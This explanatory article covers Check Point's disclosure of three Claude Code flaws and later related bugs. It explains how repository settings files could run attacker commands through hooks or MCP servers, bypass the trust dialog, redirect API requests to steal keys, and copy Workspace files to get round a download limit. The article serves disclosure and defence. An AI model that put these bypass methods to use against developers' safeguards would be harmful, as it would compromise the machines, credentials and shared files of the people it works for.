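# Check Point's Claude Code flaws: how malicious project files could run code and steal API keys

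## What is Claude Code, and why can a project's files make it run commands?

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It uses a language model to read and edit files and run commands. On February 25, 2026, the security company Check Point published three flaws in it. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed that settings files in a downloaded project could run an attacker's commands on a developer's machine or send the attacker the developer's API key, the secret string that identifies which account to bill when software calls Anthropic's models. Anthropic had fixed all three before publication.

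Developers usually start Claude Code from a terminal, a text window for typing commands to the computer. They go to their project's folder, type `claude`, and describe a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test. The language model runs on remote servers. The program on the developer's machine sends the model the request and some material from the project, receives the model's proposed next step, carries it out and returns the result, repeating this until the task is done. A step may be an edit to a file or a shell command, which is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program. Claude Code uses shell commands to run tests, build the software and manage the project's history.

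### Permission prompts

Claude Code runs under the account of the person who started it. A shell command it launches can normally read and change whatever that person can, often including other projects and the credentials for company servers. Claude Code keeps its own file-editing tools inside the project folder unless the user agrees otherwise, but Anthropic cautioned in its security documentation of November 2026 that an approved shell command "can still write anywhere your user account can". According to the same documentation, Claude Code on Linux stores API keys in a file that only the user's account can read, which protects them from other people who use the machine but not from a command running as the user. Developers who want a tighter limit can turn on a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach.

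The everyday safeguard is a question. While Check Point was testing Claude Code in 2025, every session began with permission to read and nothing more. Anthropic's *How we approach security*, in its version of October 2025, promised that Claude Code would ask for approval before it ran any command in Bash, a widely used shell. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a choice between yes, no, and yes without asking again. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, as of May 2026, gave the duration of each approval: consent to edit files lapsed at the end of the session, while a user could approve a particular shell command permanently for that project. Some commands that only read run with no prompt at all. One of them is `git status`, which lists the files that have changed since the last recorded version. (Git is the standard program for keeping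 a project's change history.)

By November 2026, sessions in the terminal and in the editor Visual Studio Code started by default in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The previous default is still available as Manual mode.

Both modes check actions that the model wants to take. Anthropic stressed in October 2026 that the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so text that persuades the model to try something forbidden doesn't change them. This is a sensible defence against a misled model, but a project can also supply commands directly to the program through its configuration, without involving the model. A developer could read every permission prompt carefully and never see one for such a command.

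### Settings that travel with the code

A repository is a project's folder of files together with its change history, and developers copy, or "clone", it to their own machines. A team that shares a repository usually wants Claude Code to work the same way for everyone, with the same commands allowed and the same tools connected. Setting this up by hand on each machine is tedious, and the setups become different over time. So Claude Code reads a project settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, in the repository. Once the team commits the file (records it in the shared history), every new clone includes the settings.

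This convenience carries a risk because, as Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed out, any contributor with commit access can change the project settings file, like any other file in the repository. In a stranger's repository, the stranger wrote the settings file too. Donenfeld and Vanunu add that developers tend to regard such files as metadata and seldom review them as closely as code.

Claude Code reads settings from several places, including the project settings file. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the order below, highest first, as of October 2026. If the same setting appears in more than one place, the higher one normally applies.

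| Level | Where the settings are | Whom they affect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Managed | A file or policy that the employer deploys | Everyone the employer deploys it to |
| Command line | Options that the user types when starting Claude Code | The user, for one session |
| Project local | `.claude/settings.local.json` | The user, in one project |
| Project | `.claude/settings.json` | Everyone who works in the project |
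| User | `~/.claude/settings.json`, in the user's home folder | The user, in every project on the machine |

The user's general settings have the lowest priority, below the repository's. This is reasonable for a team, since the project's conventions ought to take priority over a newcomer's habits, and anyone who disagrees can still override them in the project local file. But in an unfamiliar repository, the same order lets the repository's author override the user's defaults. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that if a developer turns off every hook (a command that Claude Code runs automatically) in the user settings, a repository's project settings can turn them back on.

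Claude Code merges settings that are lists instead of choosing between them, so a project's hooks run in addition to the user's own. A repository cannot supply some other settings at all. As of October 2026, Anthropic says these include the setting that starts a session in the mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

### Hooks, MCP servers and environment variables

Check Point's three flaws each involved a different feature that a repository can configure. Teams have ordinary uses for all of them.

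A hook is a shell command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session or just after an edit. Anthropic's guide to hooks gives code formatting as an example. Many teams use a program called Prettier to keep spacing and line breaks consistent, and a hook in the project settings file can make Claude Code run Prettier on each file the model edits. The team could instead ask the model to run Prettier, but the model might skip that step, while Claude Code runs the hook after every edit. Other hooks block actions, such as changes to production files.

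That reliability is why teams like hooks, and it is also what makes a hostile one dangerous. In its reference documentation of November 2026, Anthropic warned that hooks of this kind run with the user's full permissions and can delete any file that the user's account can reach. (Newer kinds of hook can call a web address or consult a model; the shell command is the kind that matters here.)

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools to the agent. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* includes an example in which a developer can ask for the email addresses of ten users who tried a new feature, and the agent queries the company's PostgreSQL database for them. A team lists its shared servers in a file named `.mcp.json` at the top of the repository.

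Many MCP servers run on the developer's own computer rather than on a remote machine. For a local server, the entry in `.mcp.json` contains a command that Claude Code must run to start the server and connect to it. Nothing in the file format ensures that the command starts the expected program, such as a database connector. Claude Code therefore has a separate approval prompt for servers that a repository defines, and the second flaw Check Point found was a way to bypass that prompt.

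Environment variables are named values that a program reads from outside its own code. Developers use them for details that differ between machines or companies. The project settings file can define them in a block called `env`. One of them, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, sets the address that receives Claude Code's API requests, by default Anthropic's own. Some companies set it to a gateway, their own server that all traffic to the models passes through, so that they can monitor use and apply company policy. An employer can also fix the address in managed settings and, according to Anthropic, have Claude Code refuse to connect anywhere else.

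This variable only changes where requests go and, unlike a hook or an entry in `.mcp.json`, doesn't execute anything on the developer's machine. But each request carries the developer's credential, so whoever runs the machine at that address can collect it. Exporting the correct address in the shell doesn't prevent this, because Anthropic states that a value from a settings file takes precedence over one from the shell. In the same guidance, Anthropic tells teams to keep credentials out of the project settings file, because everyone who clones the repository would receive them.

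### The trust dialog

People often clone repositories they know little about, to try out a tool, follow a tutorial, or look into a bug in someone else's library. If Claude Code acted on a project's configuration immediately, opening such a repository would run whatever commands its author had put in that configuration. Claude Code therefore shows a trust dialog when a user first starts it in a folder. The dialog asks whether the user trusts the folder, and the project's configuration is supposed to have no effect until the user agrees.

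According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, Claude Code holds back hooks from every settings file, including the user's own, until the user accepts. It also holds back most values in the `env` block and any rules that would let commands run without a prompt. Rules that forbid something or require an extra prompt apply immediately, since they can only make a session more restrictive. Once the user accepts, Claude Code remembers the answer, and inside a repository the answer covers the whole repository.

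Accepting the folder therefore lets Claude Code run the project's hooks from then on without asking again, as well as read its files. The dialog, which Anthropic has reworded since Check Point's tests, has to make this clear to a developer who may be in a hurry to start work. The security company Adversa AI found that three competing coding agents, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, also start a project's MCP servers once the developer has accepted the folder.

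Developers can use the `-p` option to run Claude Code from a script when nobody is present to answer questions. Anthropic documents that Claude Code then skips the dialog and treats the folder as trusted, so hooks from the repository run even if no one has approved the folder.

In an interactive session, a boundary like this can fail before or after the user answers the trust dialog. If code from the project runs before the user answers, the answer makes no difference, which is a defect under any interpretation. If the code runs only after the user accepts, but with no further prompt, whether that is a flaw depends on what the user could reasonably have understood from the dialog.

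Code editors had already had flaws that let a project's code run before the user trusted it. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, an article for the code-security company Sonar, Nizry compares Anthropic's dialog to the one in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, which also asks about an unfamiliar folder before giving it full use of the editor. Attackers could bypass that question in Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891), and a similar one in JetBrains editors before version 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346).

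The attack used `git status`, a command that Claude Code also treats as harmless enough to run without asking. Git reads some of its settings from `.git/config`, a file inside the project. One of these settings, `core.fsmonitor`, names a program that Git runs to find out which files have changed, so that it doesn't have to check every file in a large project itself. An attacker could put a different command there. When the editor opened the folder, it ran `git status`, and Git ran the attacker's command before the user had agreed to anything. The dialog itself worked as designed, but the editor had already started Git, which accepts commands from the project's own files.

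Claude Code's current rules reflect that history. In Manual mode, it asks before running a command that moves to another folder and then runs Git there because, according to Anthropic, Git can execute code belonging to the new folder. The editor flaws were in one respect harder to exploit than a hostile project settings file would be. A committed `.claude/settings.json` arrives with every clone, but an ordinary `git clone` does not copy the author's `.git/config`, so an attacker would typically have had to deliver the whole folder another way, such as in a downloaded archive.

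## How did the three flaws work?

Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu found the first flaw, then found each of the other two while following up the one before it. To exploit any of them, an attacker only had to put text in one or two configuration files and get a developer to start Claude Code in the project folder.

### Hooks: a command that ran once the user accepted

An attacker can use the hooks flaw by adding a hook to `.claude/settings.json`. Donenfeld and Vanunu attached theirs to `SessionStart`, the event at the beginning of a session, and gave it a command that opens the Calculator app. Security researchers often open a calculator as a harmless way to show that they can start a program of their choice.

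They then acted as the victim and typed `claude` in the folder. Claude Code displayed its trust dialog, headed "Do you trust the files in this folder?", which included a warning about reading files and a line about Claude Code executing files "with your permission". When they chose "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened immediately.

They had expected another prompt first, partly because of that line and partly because Claude Code asked for approval before the model ran a Bash script. The hook ran without a prompt, and the session looked normal afterwards. A real attacker would pick a command that opens no window, so the developer would see no sign of the attack.

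Donenfeld and Vanunu then replaced the calculator with a reverse shell. A shell usually takes commands from the person at the keyboard. In a reverse shell, the victim's machine connects to the attacker's machine and runs whatever commands it receives. Firewalls mostly block incoming connections, so this outgoing one often gets through. The attacker can then look around the machine and run commands as if they were the developer.

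A reasonable person would have taken "with your permission" to mean that Claude Code would ask again, although one could argue that this was no flaw because anyone who trusts a project's files has also trusted its settings file. In the advisory text in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic conceded that the warning "did not properly document" what "Yes, proceed" allowed, and that this might not have been clear to a user. On that account, the hook ran when Anthropic meant it to, and the fault was in the explanation.

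### MCP servers: a command that ran before the user could answer

Donenfeld and Vanunu next looked at `.mcp.json` and wrote an entry for a fake server whose start command opened the calculator. By then Anthropic had responded to their report on hooks by rewriting the trust dialog to warn that Claude Code might run commands from `.mcp.json` and to stress the risk of proceeding. The researchers thought this would make it much harder to persuade a victim to accept, so they looked for a way to run the command without consent.

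In Claude Code's settings documentation, Check Point's researchers found two settings that approve servers defined in a project's `.mcp.json`. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves all of them, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves servers by name. With either setting, new team members don't have to approve the shared servers themselves.

However, Claude Code also accepted these settings from the project settings file. An attacker could therefore put the command in `.mcp.json` and approve it in `.claude/settings.json`, even though the user was meant to approve MCP servers. Anyone who cloned the repository would get both files.

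When Donenfeld and Vanunu typed `claude`, the command ran immediately, before anyone could have read the trust dialog. The calculator opened on top of the still unanswered dialog, so a developer who read the new warning and refused would have been too late. As with the hooks flaw, the researchers then replaced the calculator with a reverse shell and took control of the test machine.

This is execution before trust, the same kind of failure as in the older code editors that ran `git status` in a folder the user had not yet approved. GCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes it to a bug in how Anthropic implemented the dialog. The victim only had to start Claude Code in the attacker's folder.

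### The API key: requests that left before the user could answer

After finding two ways to run commands, Donenfeld and Vanunu wanted to know what else the project settings file could control. They noticed `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the variable that sets where Claude Code sends its API requests. At first they saw it as a convenience for their own research. They pointed it at mitmproxy, a program that sits between a client and a server and displays the traffic, so they could watch Claude Code communicate with Anthropic.

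The researchers started Claude Code and saw several requests go through the proxy before they had touched the trust dialog. These seemed to be prompts that prepared the session, and they contained the names of files in the repository and recent commit messages (developers' notes on each recorded change). Every request also had an authorization header, which identifies the account to the server, and this header contained the researchers' full API key in plain text.

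To turn the test setup into an attack, an attacker would only need to replace the proxy's address with that of their own server and commit the settings file. Anyone who cloned the repository and typed `claude` would then send the attacker their key, without having answered any question. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because encryption only protects data in transit and the attacker runs the server that receives it.

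Security software that looks for suspicious programs would have little to find, since none of the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. The session could also look normal, because an attacker's server could pass the requests on to Anthropic, as mitmproxy did, and return the model's answers. If the developer then accepted the dialog and started work, later requests would presumably go through the same server, carrying whatever source code the model needed to see. The valuable part of the first requests is the API key, since an attacker who wrote the repository already knows its file names and commit messages.

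### What a stolen key opened

The obvious use of a stolen key is to run queries at the victim's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu read Anthropic's API documentation to see what else a key allowed and found Workspaces, which organizations use to group API keys and other resources by team or project. An application can store documents in a Workspace through the Files API and refer to them in later requests to the model. These files belong to the Workspace, whichever key uploaded them. Anthropic's *Files API* page now has a prominent warning that any key with access to a Workspace can reach every file uploaded there.

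A rule against downloading uploaded files seemed to limit the damage. The researchers created a Workspace with two keys and uploaded a file, but the API's response marked it as not downloadable, and their attempt to download it failed. According to the documentation, users can download only files that Claude has produced with the code execution tool, which lets the model run programs in a container on a server, or with "skills", which are packaged sets of instructions for particular tasks.

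So the researchers used the API key to ask Claude to copy the uploaded document under a slightly different name. The code execution tool wrote the copy, which then counted as Claude's own output. The researchers downloaded it and confirmed that the contents were identical.

Donenfeld and Vanunu didn't regard the download rule as a security boundary, reasoning that people who can upload files to a Workspace typically have the originals anyway. That is true of colleagues but not of someone who has stolen an API key. The rule probably offered little protection even without the copying trick, because the Files API exists to let the model read files. Anthropic's example asks Claude to summarize an uploaded document, and someone with a stolen key could ask for much more of its contents.

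The researchers concluded that a stolen key gives "complete read and write access" to the Workspace's files. According to the current documentation, however, nobody can modify a file after uploading it, so an attacker can add and delete files but can't alter them in place. Anthropic already warned in the version from around the time of the research that users cannot recover deleted files. That version also limited storage to 100 GB for a whole organization, a limit that is now 1 TB. Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed out that an attacker could fill the space with junk, which would have stopped uploads in the organization's other Workspaces too. An attacker could also use up the account's credits, leaving the owner with a large bill or, once the account reached its budget or rate limit, with applications that no longer worked.

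Donenfeld and Vanunu note that the hooks and MCP flaws compromised a single developer's machine, whereas one stolen API key may expose an entire team's shared resources. The contrast is useful, but it somewhat understates the harm from the other two flaws, because a command running as the developer, such as a reverse shell, can usually read the same key from the machine, along with source code and other credentials.

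A stolen key works from any computer until somebody revokes it. The victim may struggle to find out what the thief did, because Anthropic's log of file uploads, downloads and deletions covers only organizations that have switched on its Compliance API, and doesn't include activity from before they did so. How much the thief can reach depends on how the organization has arranged its Workspaces. Anthropic recommends separate Workspaces for files that must stay apart, with each key limited to one Workspace. A company that never used the Files API would lose money and perhaps service, but no stored documents.

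### How the files could reach a developer

These attacks require the developer to have the attacker's files, and Donenfeld and Vanunu describe three ways this could happen. An attacker could publish a bait repository, such as a handy development tool or a tutorial, and wait for people to clone it. They could include the settings file with a genuine improvement in a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before adding it. Finally, a disgruntled employee or someone using an employee's hijacked account could commit the file to a company repository that whole teams use every day.

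The trust dialog matters most for bait repositories, because the victim has never opened the folder before. People who work on an established project have probably already accepted its folder, and Claude Code remembers the answer. If a maintainer merges a pull request containing a hostile hook, the hook can run without a dialog on each colleague's machine the next time they update their copy and start a session. For such a team, it hardly matters whether a flaw lets code run before or after the folder is trusted, and the main safeguard is the people who review changes.

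### Identifiers and severity

In its summary of the research, Check Point assigns CVE-2025-59536 only to the MCP consent bypass. The public CVE record fits only that flaw, since it concerns code that ran before the user accepted the trust dialog, and the hook ran afterwards. The hooks flaw has no CVE. Its only identifier is its GitHub security advisory number, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, and The Hacker News (2026) correctly listed it under "No CVE". Attaching CVE-2025-59536 to the hooks flaw is a common and understandable mistake, since Donenfeld and Vanunu's title gives two CVE numbers for three flaws and the CVE record mentions neither hooks nor MCP.

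None of the three flaws scores as critical on the CVSS severity scale, although Check Point calls them "critical". Under CVSS 4.0, the current version, the hooks and MCP flaws both score 8.7, which is high, and the API key flaw scores 5.3, which is medium. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, defines high as 7.0 to 8.9 and critical as 9.0 and above.

The hooks and MCP flaws are rated below critical because the victim has to do something. Both have the worst possible ratings for harm to the affected system, and an attacker needs no account or special skill. If no user action had been needed, the same ratings would have given a score of 9.3. CVSS 4.0 distinguishes "passive" interaction, such as running a program in the normal way, from "active" interaction, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) lists accepting a security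 warning as an example of the active kind. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025) nevertheless rates the hooks flaw as passive, the same as the MCP flaw. That seems to understate the user's involvement, since the victim had to click "Yes, proceed", and it means the scores don't reflect the main difference between the two flaws.

The API key flaw scores lower because its harm is rated lower. GCVE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) gives two conflicting assessments. The CVSS 4.0 assessment, which came through GitHub, has a low rating for loss of confidentiality. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, used the older CVSS 3.1, rated the loss as high, and gave the flaw a score of 7.5.

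NIST has the better case on confidentiality. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, defines a high loss as one that includes any disclosure with "a direct, serious impact", and gives the example of a stolen administrator's password. An API key that lets an attacker open a team's files and spend its money is quite close to that. But NIST also recorded that the attack needs no user interaction, although the victim has to start Claude Code. For the MCP flaw, NIST had counted that same step as required interaction. With that corrected, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 6.5, back in the medium range.

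The 5.3 also leaves out any harm beyond the vulnerable program. CVSS 4.0 has separate ratings for damage to other systems, and all of them are "none" here. Whether files on Anthropic's servers count as another system is debatable, but the Workspace access that Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated adds nothing to this score. The medium rating therefore doesn't contradict their concern about shared keys, because it hardly reflects what a thief can do with the key.

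| Flaw | Setting used | Before or after trust | User action needed | Identifier | CVSS 4.0 (3.1) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hooks | A `SessionStart` hook in `.claude/settings.json` | After | Start Claude Code and accept the trust dialog | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 (no CVE) | 8.7 (8.8) |
| MCP consent bypass | `enableAllProjectMcpServers` or `enabledMcpjsonServers` in `.claude/settings.json`, with the command in `.mcp.json` | Before | Start Claude Code | CVE-2025-59536 | 8.7 (8.8) |
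| API key theft | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in `.claude/settings.json` | Before | Start Claude Code | CVE-2026-21852 | 5.3 (7.5) |

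## How did Anthropic fix the flaws, and have the fixes held?

Check Point reported the flaws one at a time, and Anthropic patched each before the next report arrived. Check Point sent its first report on July 21, 2025, and published its findings 219 days later, on February 25, 2026.

GitLab lists 1.0.87 as the first version of Claude Code without the hooks flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first without the MCP consent bypass, and its *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) lists 2.0.65 as the first without the API key flaw. The dates below come from Donenfeld and Vanunu.

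| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | Advisory | Fixed version |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hooks | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 | August 29, 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| MCP consent bypass | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 | October 3, 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| API key theft | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 (probably by December 16) | 61 (probably 49 or fewer) | January 21, 2026 | 2.0.65 |

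The December 28 date is doubtful. Nizry writes that Anthropic had patched Sonar's own findings by December 16, in version 2.0.71. The API key fix came in an earlier version, 2.0.65, so it must have been out by then, at most 49 days after the report. Check Point may have recorded the day it confirmed the fix, or the day Anthropic told it the work was finished.

The standard installation of Claude Code updates itself, so most users got each patch without doing anything. People who update by hand had to install the new version.

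### What each patch changed

For the hooks flaw, Anthropic rewrote the warning in the trust dialog, but a hook in the project settings file still ran once the user accepted. Anthropic told Check Point that it planned further hardening over the following months to give users finer control over such risks.

The other two patches changed what Claude Code does before the user gives approval. Since version 1.0.111, it is not supposed to start any MCP server until the user approves, even if the project settings file contains one of the two approval settings. Since the API key patch, it doesn't send any API requests until the user accepts the trust dialog.

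Anthropic fixed the hooks flaw by changing what a dialog told the user, and the other two by changing when operations run. The hooks fix depends on the dialog's wording, so a rewrite could undo it, and Anthropic did rewrite the dialog in version 2.1.

According to a table in Adversa AI's May 2026 report, *TrustFall*, Anthropic patched the API key flaw by stopping project settings files from setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` at all. Check Point's account differs and is more likely to be right, because its researchers worked with Anthropic on the fix and the advisory text that GitLab reproduces attributes the flaw to requests sent before the trust prompt. Adversa's table is also unreliable on a similar point. It lists the `bypassPermissions` mode as blocked from project scope in March 2026, but according to another table in the same report, projects can still request that mode, with a warning.

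According to Check Point, the patch protects the key only until the user accepts the folder, after which Claude Code can send requests to whatever address the repository's author chose. If Anthropic had blocked the setting that controls this address, the key would be safe even after a user accepted a hostile folder.

### Other code that ran before trust

Researchers kept finding other ways for a project to act before the user had answered the dialog.

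One flaw involved Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages. Claude Code ran Yarn at startup to check its version number, and Yarn could then run plugins or another program named in the project's configuration, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). The advisory came out in November 2025, but Anthropic had fixed the flaw in version 1.0.39, before it fixed any of the three flaws Check Point found, so this flaw isn't evidence that a later patch failed.

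Nizry's findings are better evidence, because they include an incomplete fix. Claude Code ran `git status` before showing the dialog, which exposed it to the `core.fsmonitor` trick that had already worked against Visual Studio Code. Anthropic removed that command from startup in version 2.0.34, but Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the dialog. One of them, `git log`, could be made to check commit signatures using a program named in the project's Git configuration.

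Nizry also found that Claude Code ran the script named in `apiKeyHelper`, a setting for fetching an API key, directly from the project settings file. A hook could also run before the dialog appeared, which is worse than the hooks flaw Check Point had reported because the user didn't have to accept anything. Version 2.0.71 fixed all of these flaws.

Two flaws from 2026 let a project skip the dialog. *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of software flaws, describes one in which Claude Code read the permission mode from the project settings file before deciding whether to show the dialog. A repository that set `permissions.defaultMode` to `bypassPermissions` could therefore make Claude Code skip the dialog and start in a mode with no permission prompts. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-33068, in version 2.1.53.

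The other flaw involved Git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to one repository. To decide whether the user had already trusted a worktree's repository, Claude Code identified the repository from a file called `commondir`, but it didn't check the file's contents. An attacker could point the file at a folder the victim had trusted before, and the attacker's hooks would then run immediately. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), the attacker had to know or guess that folder's path. The flaw first appeared in version 2.1.63, after Anthropic had fixed the permission-mode problem, and lasted until 2.1.84.

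The problem that the MCP patch fixed came back in some form at least once. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release notes, lists a fix in version 2.1.69, dated March 5, 2026, for a bug that silently enabled every server in `.mcp.json` on first run. The entry is too short to tell whether the servers started before or after the user answered the trust dialog, but in either case the separate approval for servers had stopped working for a time.

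In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security published a set of flaws involving Git, which it called GitSpawn. Two were in Claude Code. One was the `core.fsmonitor` route, which Anthropic had fixed after Sonar's report but which came back in June, according to the blogger paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026). The website Hyrax reports that version 2.1.196 closed it. Claude Code now blanks the `core.fsmonitor` setting every time it calls Git, and grith, which makes a security product for coding agents, found that this stopped the attack in its own test.

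The other GitSpawn route used a feature called ultrareview and ran the attacker's command before the trust prompt appeared. It still worked in version 2.1.252 when Manifold published its report. On October 30, Anthropic announced that the `/ultrareview` command would check whether the user trusts the folder before running Git. The change is probably a response to the same problem, but Anthropic didn't link it to Manifold's report, and a check on a command the user types may not cover everything that happens at startup.

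In all these cases, Claude Code has to learn something about a project before it can start: which files have changed, where to get a key, which permission mode to use, or whether the user already knows the folder. It looked for the answers in files that the project's author controlled, or asked programs such as Git and Yarn that take instructions from those files. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Manifold's researchers, who attribute the GitSpawn flaws to "the ordinary plumbing underneath" rather than the model.

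Nizry's remedy is to run commands and load risky settings only after the user has accepted. Anthropic has been doing this one feature at a time. Before version 2.1.207, for example, Claude Code could accept MCP approvals from a `.claude/settings.local.json` file in a folder the user had never trusted, provided that Git wasn't tracking the file. Claude Code now applies those approvals, and runs Git to check the file's status, only once the user has trusted the folder. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic did the same for extra folders that a user adds to a session. These folders can no longer register plugin sources until the user has accepted a dialog for each one.

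None of these later reports shows the API key flaw returning, or the two MCP approval settings bypassing the trust dialog again in the way Check Point described. The patches held against the specific attacks they were meant to block. But there were so many other ways to get the same result that a developer running a fully patched copy in early 2026 still couldn't rely on the dialog to keep a stranger's code from running.

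### The argument over what "yes" means

Anthropic and its critics disagree about what may run once the user has accepted.

In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced the trust dialog it had strengthened after Check Point's first report. The old dialog warned about `.mcp.json` and, according to Adversa AI, offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The new one shows the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP servers or list the commands about to run, and users can't decline the servers alone. The cursor starts on "Yes, I trust this folder", so pressing Enter accepts.

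Adversa's researcher, Rony Utevsky, tested version 2.1.129 with the same two files as Check Point's MCP attack. Nothing ran before Utevsky answered the dialog, so the September 2025 patch was working. As soon as Utevsky pressed Enter, the server started without another prompt and with access to everything the user's account could reach.

Anthropic declined the report. It says the trust dialog is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and that a user who accepts it has consented to everything in that configuration, including `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. The flaw Check Point found was real because the code ran before the dialog. Anthropic considers it intended behavior for code to run after the user accepts.

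Adversa doesn't dispute where Anthropic has drawn the boundary, but argues that users aren't giving informed consent. It says a reasonable person would take "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and wouldn't expect programs to start at once with access to login keys, cloud credentials and other projects on the machine. Adversa slightly overstates its case when it complains that the dialog no longer mentions code execution, since the dialog includes the words "execute files". Its objection to the dialog's use of "here" is stronger, because an MCP server can read and change files far outside the project folder.

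A single boundary is defensible because developers who trust a project will often build it or run its tests within minutes, which runs the author's code with the same permissions. A separate barrier for MCP servers also wouldn't stop hooks from running. An attacker needs only one place to hide a command, and Datadog Security Labs lists many others in a project, including editor tasks, container settings and files that programming languages load when they start.

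However, if one question has to cover all of that, its wording has to make that clear. Anthropic conceded this in its August 2025 advisory for the hooks flaw, which also let code run after the user had granted trust, when it blamed the dialog's wording. Adversa made much the same complaint the following spring about a dialog that was less specific than the one it replaced. Adversa leaves the hooks advisory out of its list of earlier patches, though no other case supports its argument as well. Anthropic could address the complaint without moving its boundary by restoring the old warning.

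Adversa also argues that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. In the version it tested, a project that asked for `bypassPermissions` triggered a second dialog in red text, with the cursor on "No, exit", but a project that approved its own MCP servers did not. Adversa considers the MCP settings more dangerous because a server's command runs at startup, whereas bypass mode does no harm until the model uses a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that an extra layer of defence on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

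Adversa overstates the difference in what an attacker could reach. In bypass mode, the model can run shell commands with the user's full permissions, so the possible damage is about the same as from a malicious MCP server. But in bypass mode the attacker has to mislead the model first, while an MCP server's command runs without that step. That is a good reason to guard the MCP settings at least as carefully as bypass mode, and Anthropic's reply gives no reason to guard them less.

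By October 2026, Anthropic had stopped repositories from turning on bypass mode at all. But according to its November 2026 documentation, Claude Code ignores MCP server approvals committed to a repository only while the folder is untrusted. This suggests that those approvals count once the user accepts the folder, which would leave Adversa's route open.

Anthropic restricts other settings more tightly. According to its settings reference from the same month, a project can choose the model and the language of Claude's replies, but Claude Code ignores a project's `modelPicker`, which controls the entries in the model menu. Anthropic says this stops a cloned repository from relabelling the menu. There is no obvious reason to protect the menu more strictly than the list of programs that start on the user's machine.

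### A trusted folder and a stranger's branch

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes a case in which the victim, unlike Adversa's, is not asked about the hostile project.

The maintainer of an open-source project opens their own repository in Claude Code and reasonably trusts it. Months later, a stranger sends a pull request. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch, a separate line of changes in the same repository, and starts Claude Code to help review it. The branch includes a new `.mcp.json`, and Claude Code runs the command in it before the maintainer types anything. Immersive Labs found that this worked even when the user hadn't signed in to an account.

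Anthropic called the behaviour "working as designed". It said that trust in a folder extends to "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches", as it does in Visual Studio Code. It added that the trust prompt isn't meant to prevent malicious changes to a repository the user already trusts, and that being signed in isn't a security boundary.

Immersive Labs reported that no approval prompt appeared, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's security documentation of November 2026, which describes a separate prompt for MCP servers. Anthropic may have changed the behaviour in between, or something in the test setup may have approved the server. Which explanation is right makes little practical difference if Claude Code accepts approvals committed to the repository in a trusted folder, because the stranger could put the approval setting in the same branch.

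Immersive Labs accepts that Anthropic applied its own rule correctly, but objects to the rule. It argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone may propose for it. This is a stronger case than Adversa's. Adversa's victim arguably should have looked at the project before accepting it, but the maintainer's answer came months before the hostile file existed, and starting Claude Code was part of an attempt to inspect it. The comparison with Visual Studio Code shows that Anthropic's rule is conventional, but not that it suits a program people open to review a stranger's code.

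The proposed remedy would make trust expire when the configuration changes. Claude Code would store a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for `.mcp.json`, the settings files and anything else it treats as executable configuration. It would recompute the hashes at each start. If one had changed, Claude Code would name the file, explain why the change matters and ask the user to trust the folder again. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* raises the same problem, that agents ask once about files that can change at any time.

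Immersive Labs admits that legitimate changes would also trigger the question, and that some users would click through it. That drawback seems modest, since most teams edit these files far less often than their code. A bigger weakness is that hashes of the configuration wouldn't catch every hostile branch. If a project already has a hook that runs a script stored in the repository, an attacker can change the script without changing the hook.

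## Have attackers used project files this way, and what protects developers?

Attackers have used Claude Code's settings files on a large scale since at least May 2026. They have relied on features that work as Anthropic designed them, mostly hooks. No security company that documented these attacks has attributed any of them to the three flaws Check Point found.

That doesn't prove nobody exploited the flaws. The API key flaw ran nothing on the victim's machine, so a victim might have noticed only an unexplained bill. But attackers now have little reason to look for unpatched copies, because a project's hooks still run in any folder the user has accepted.

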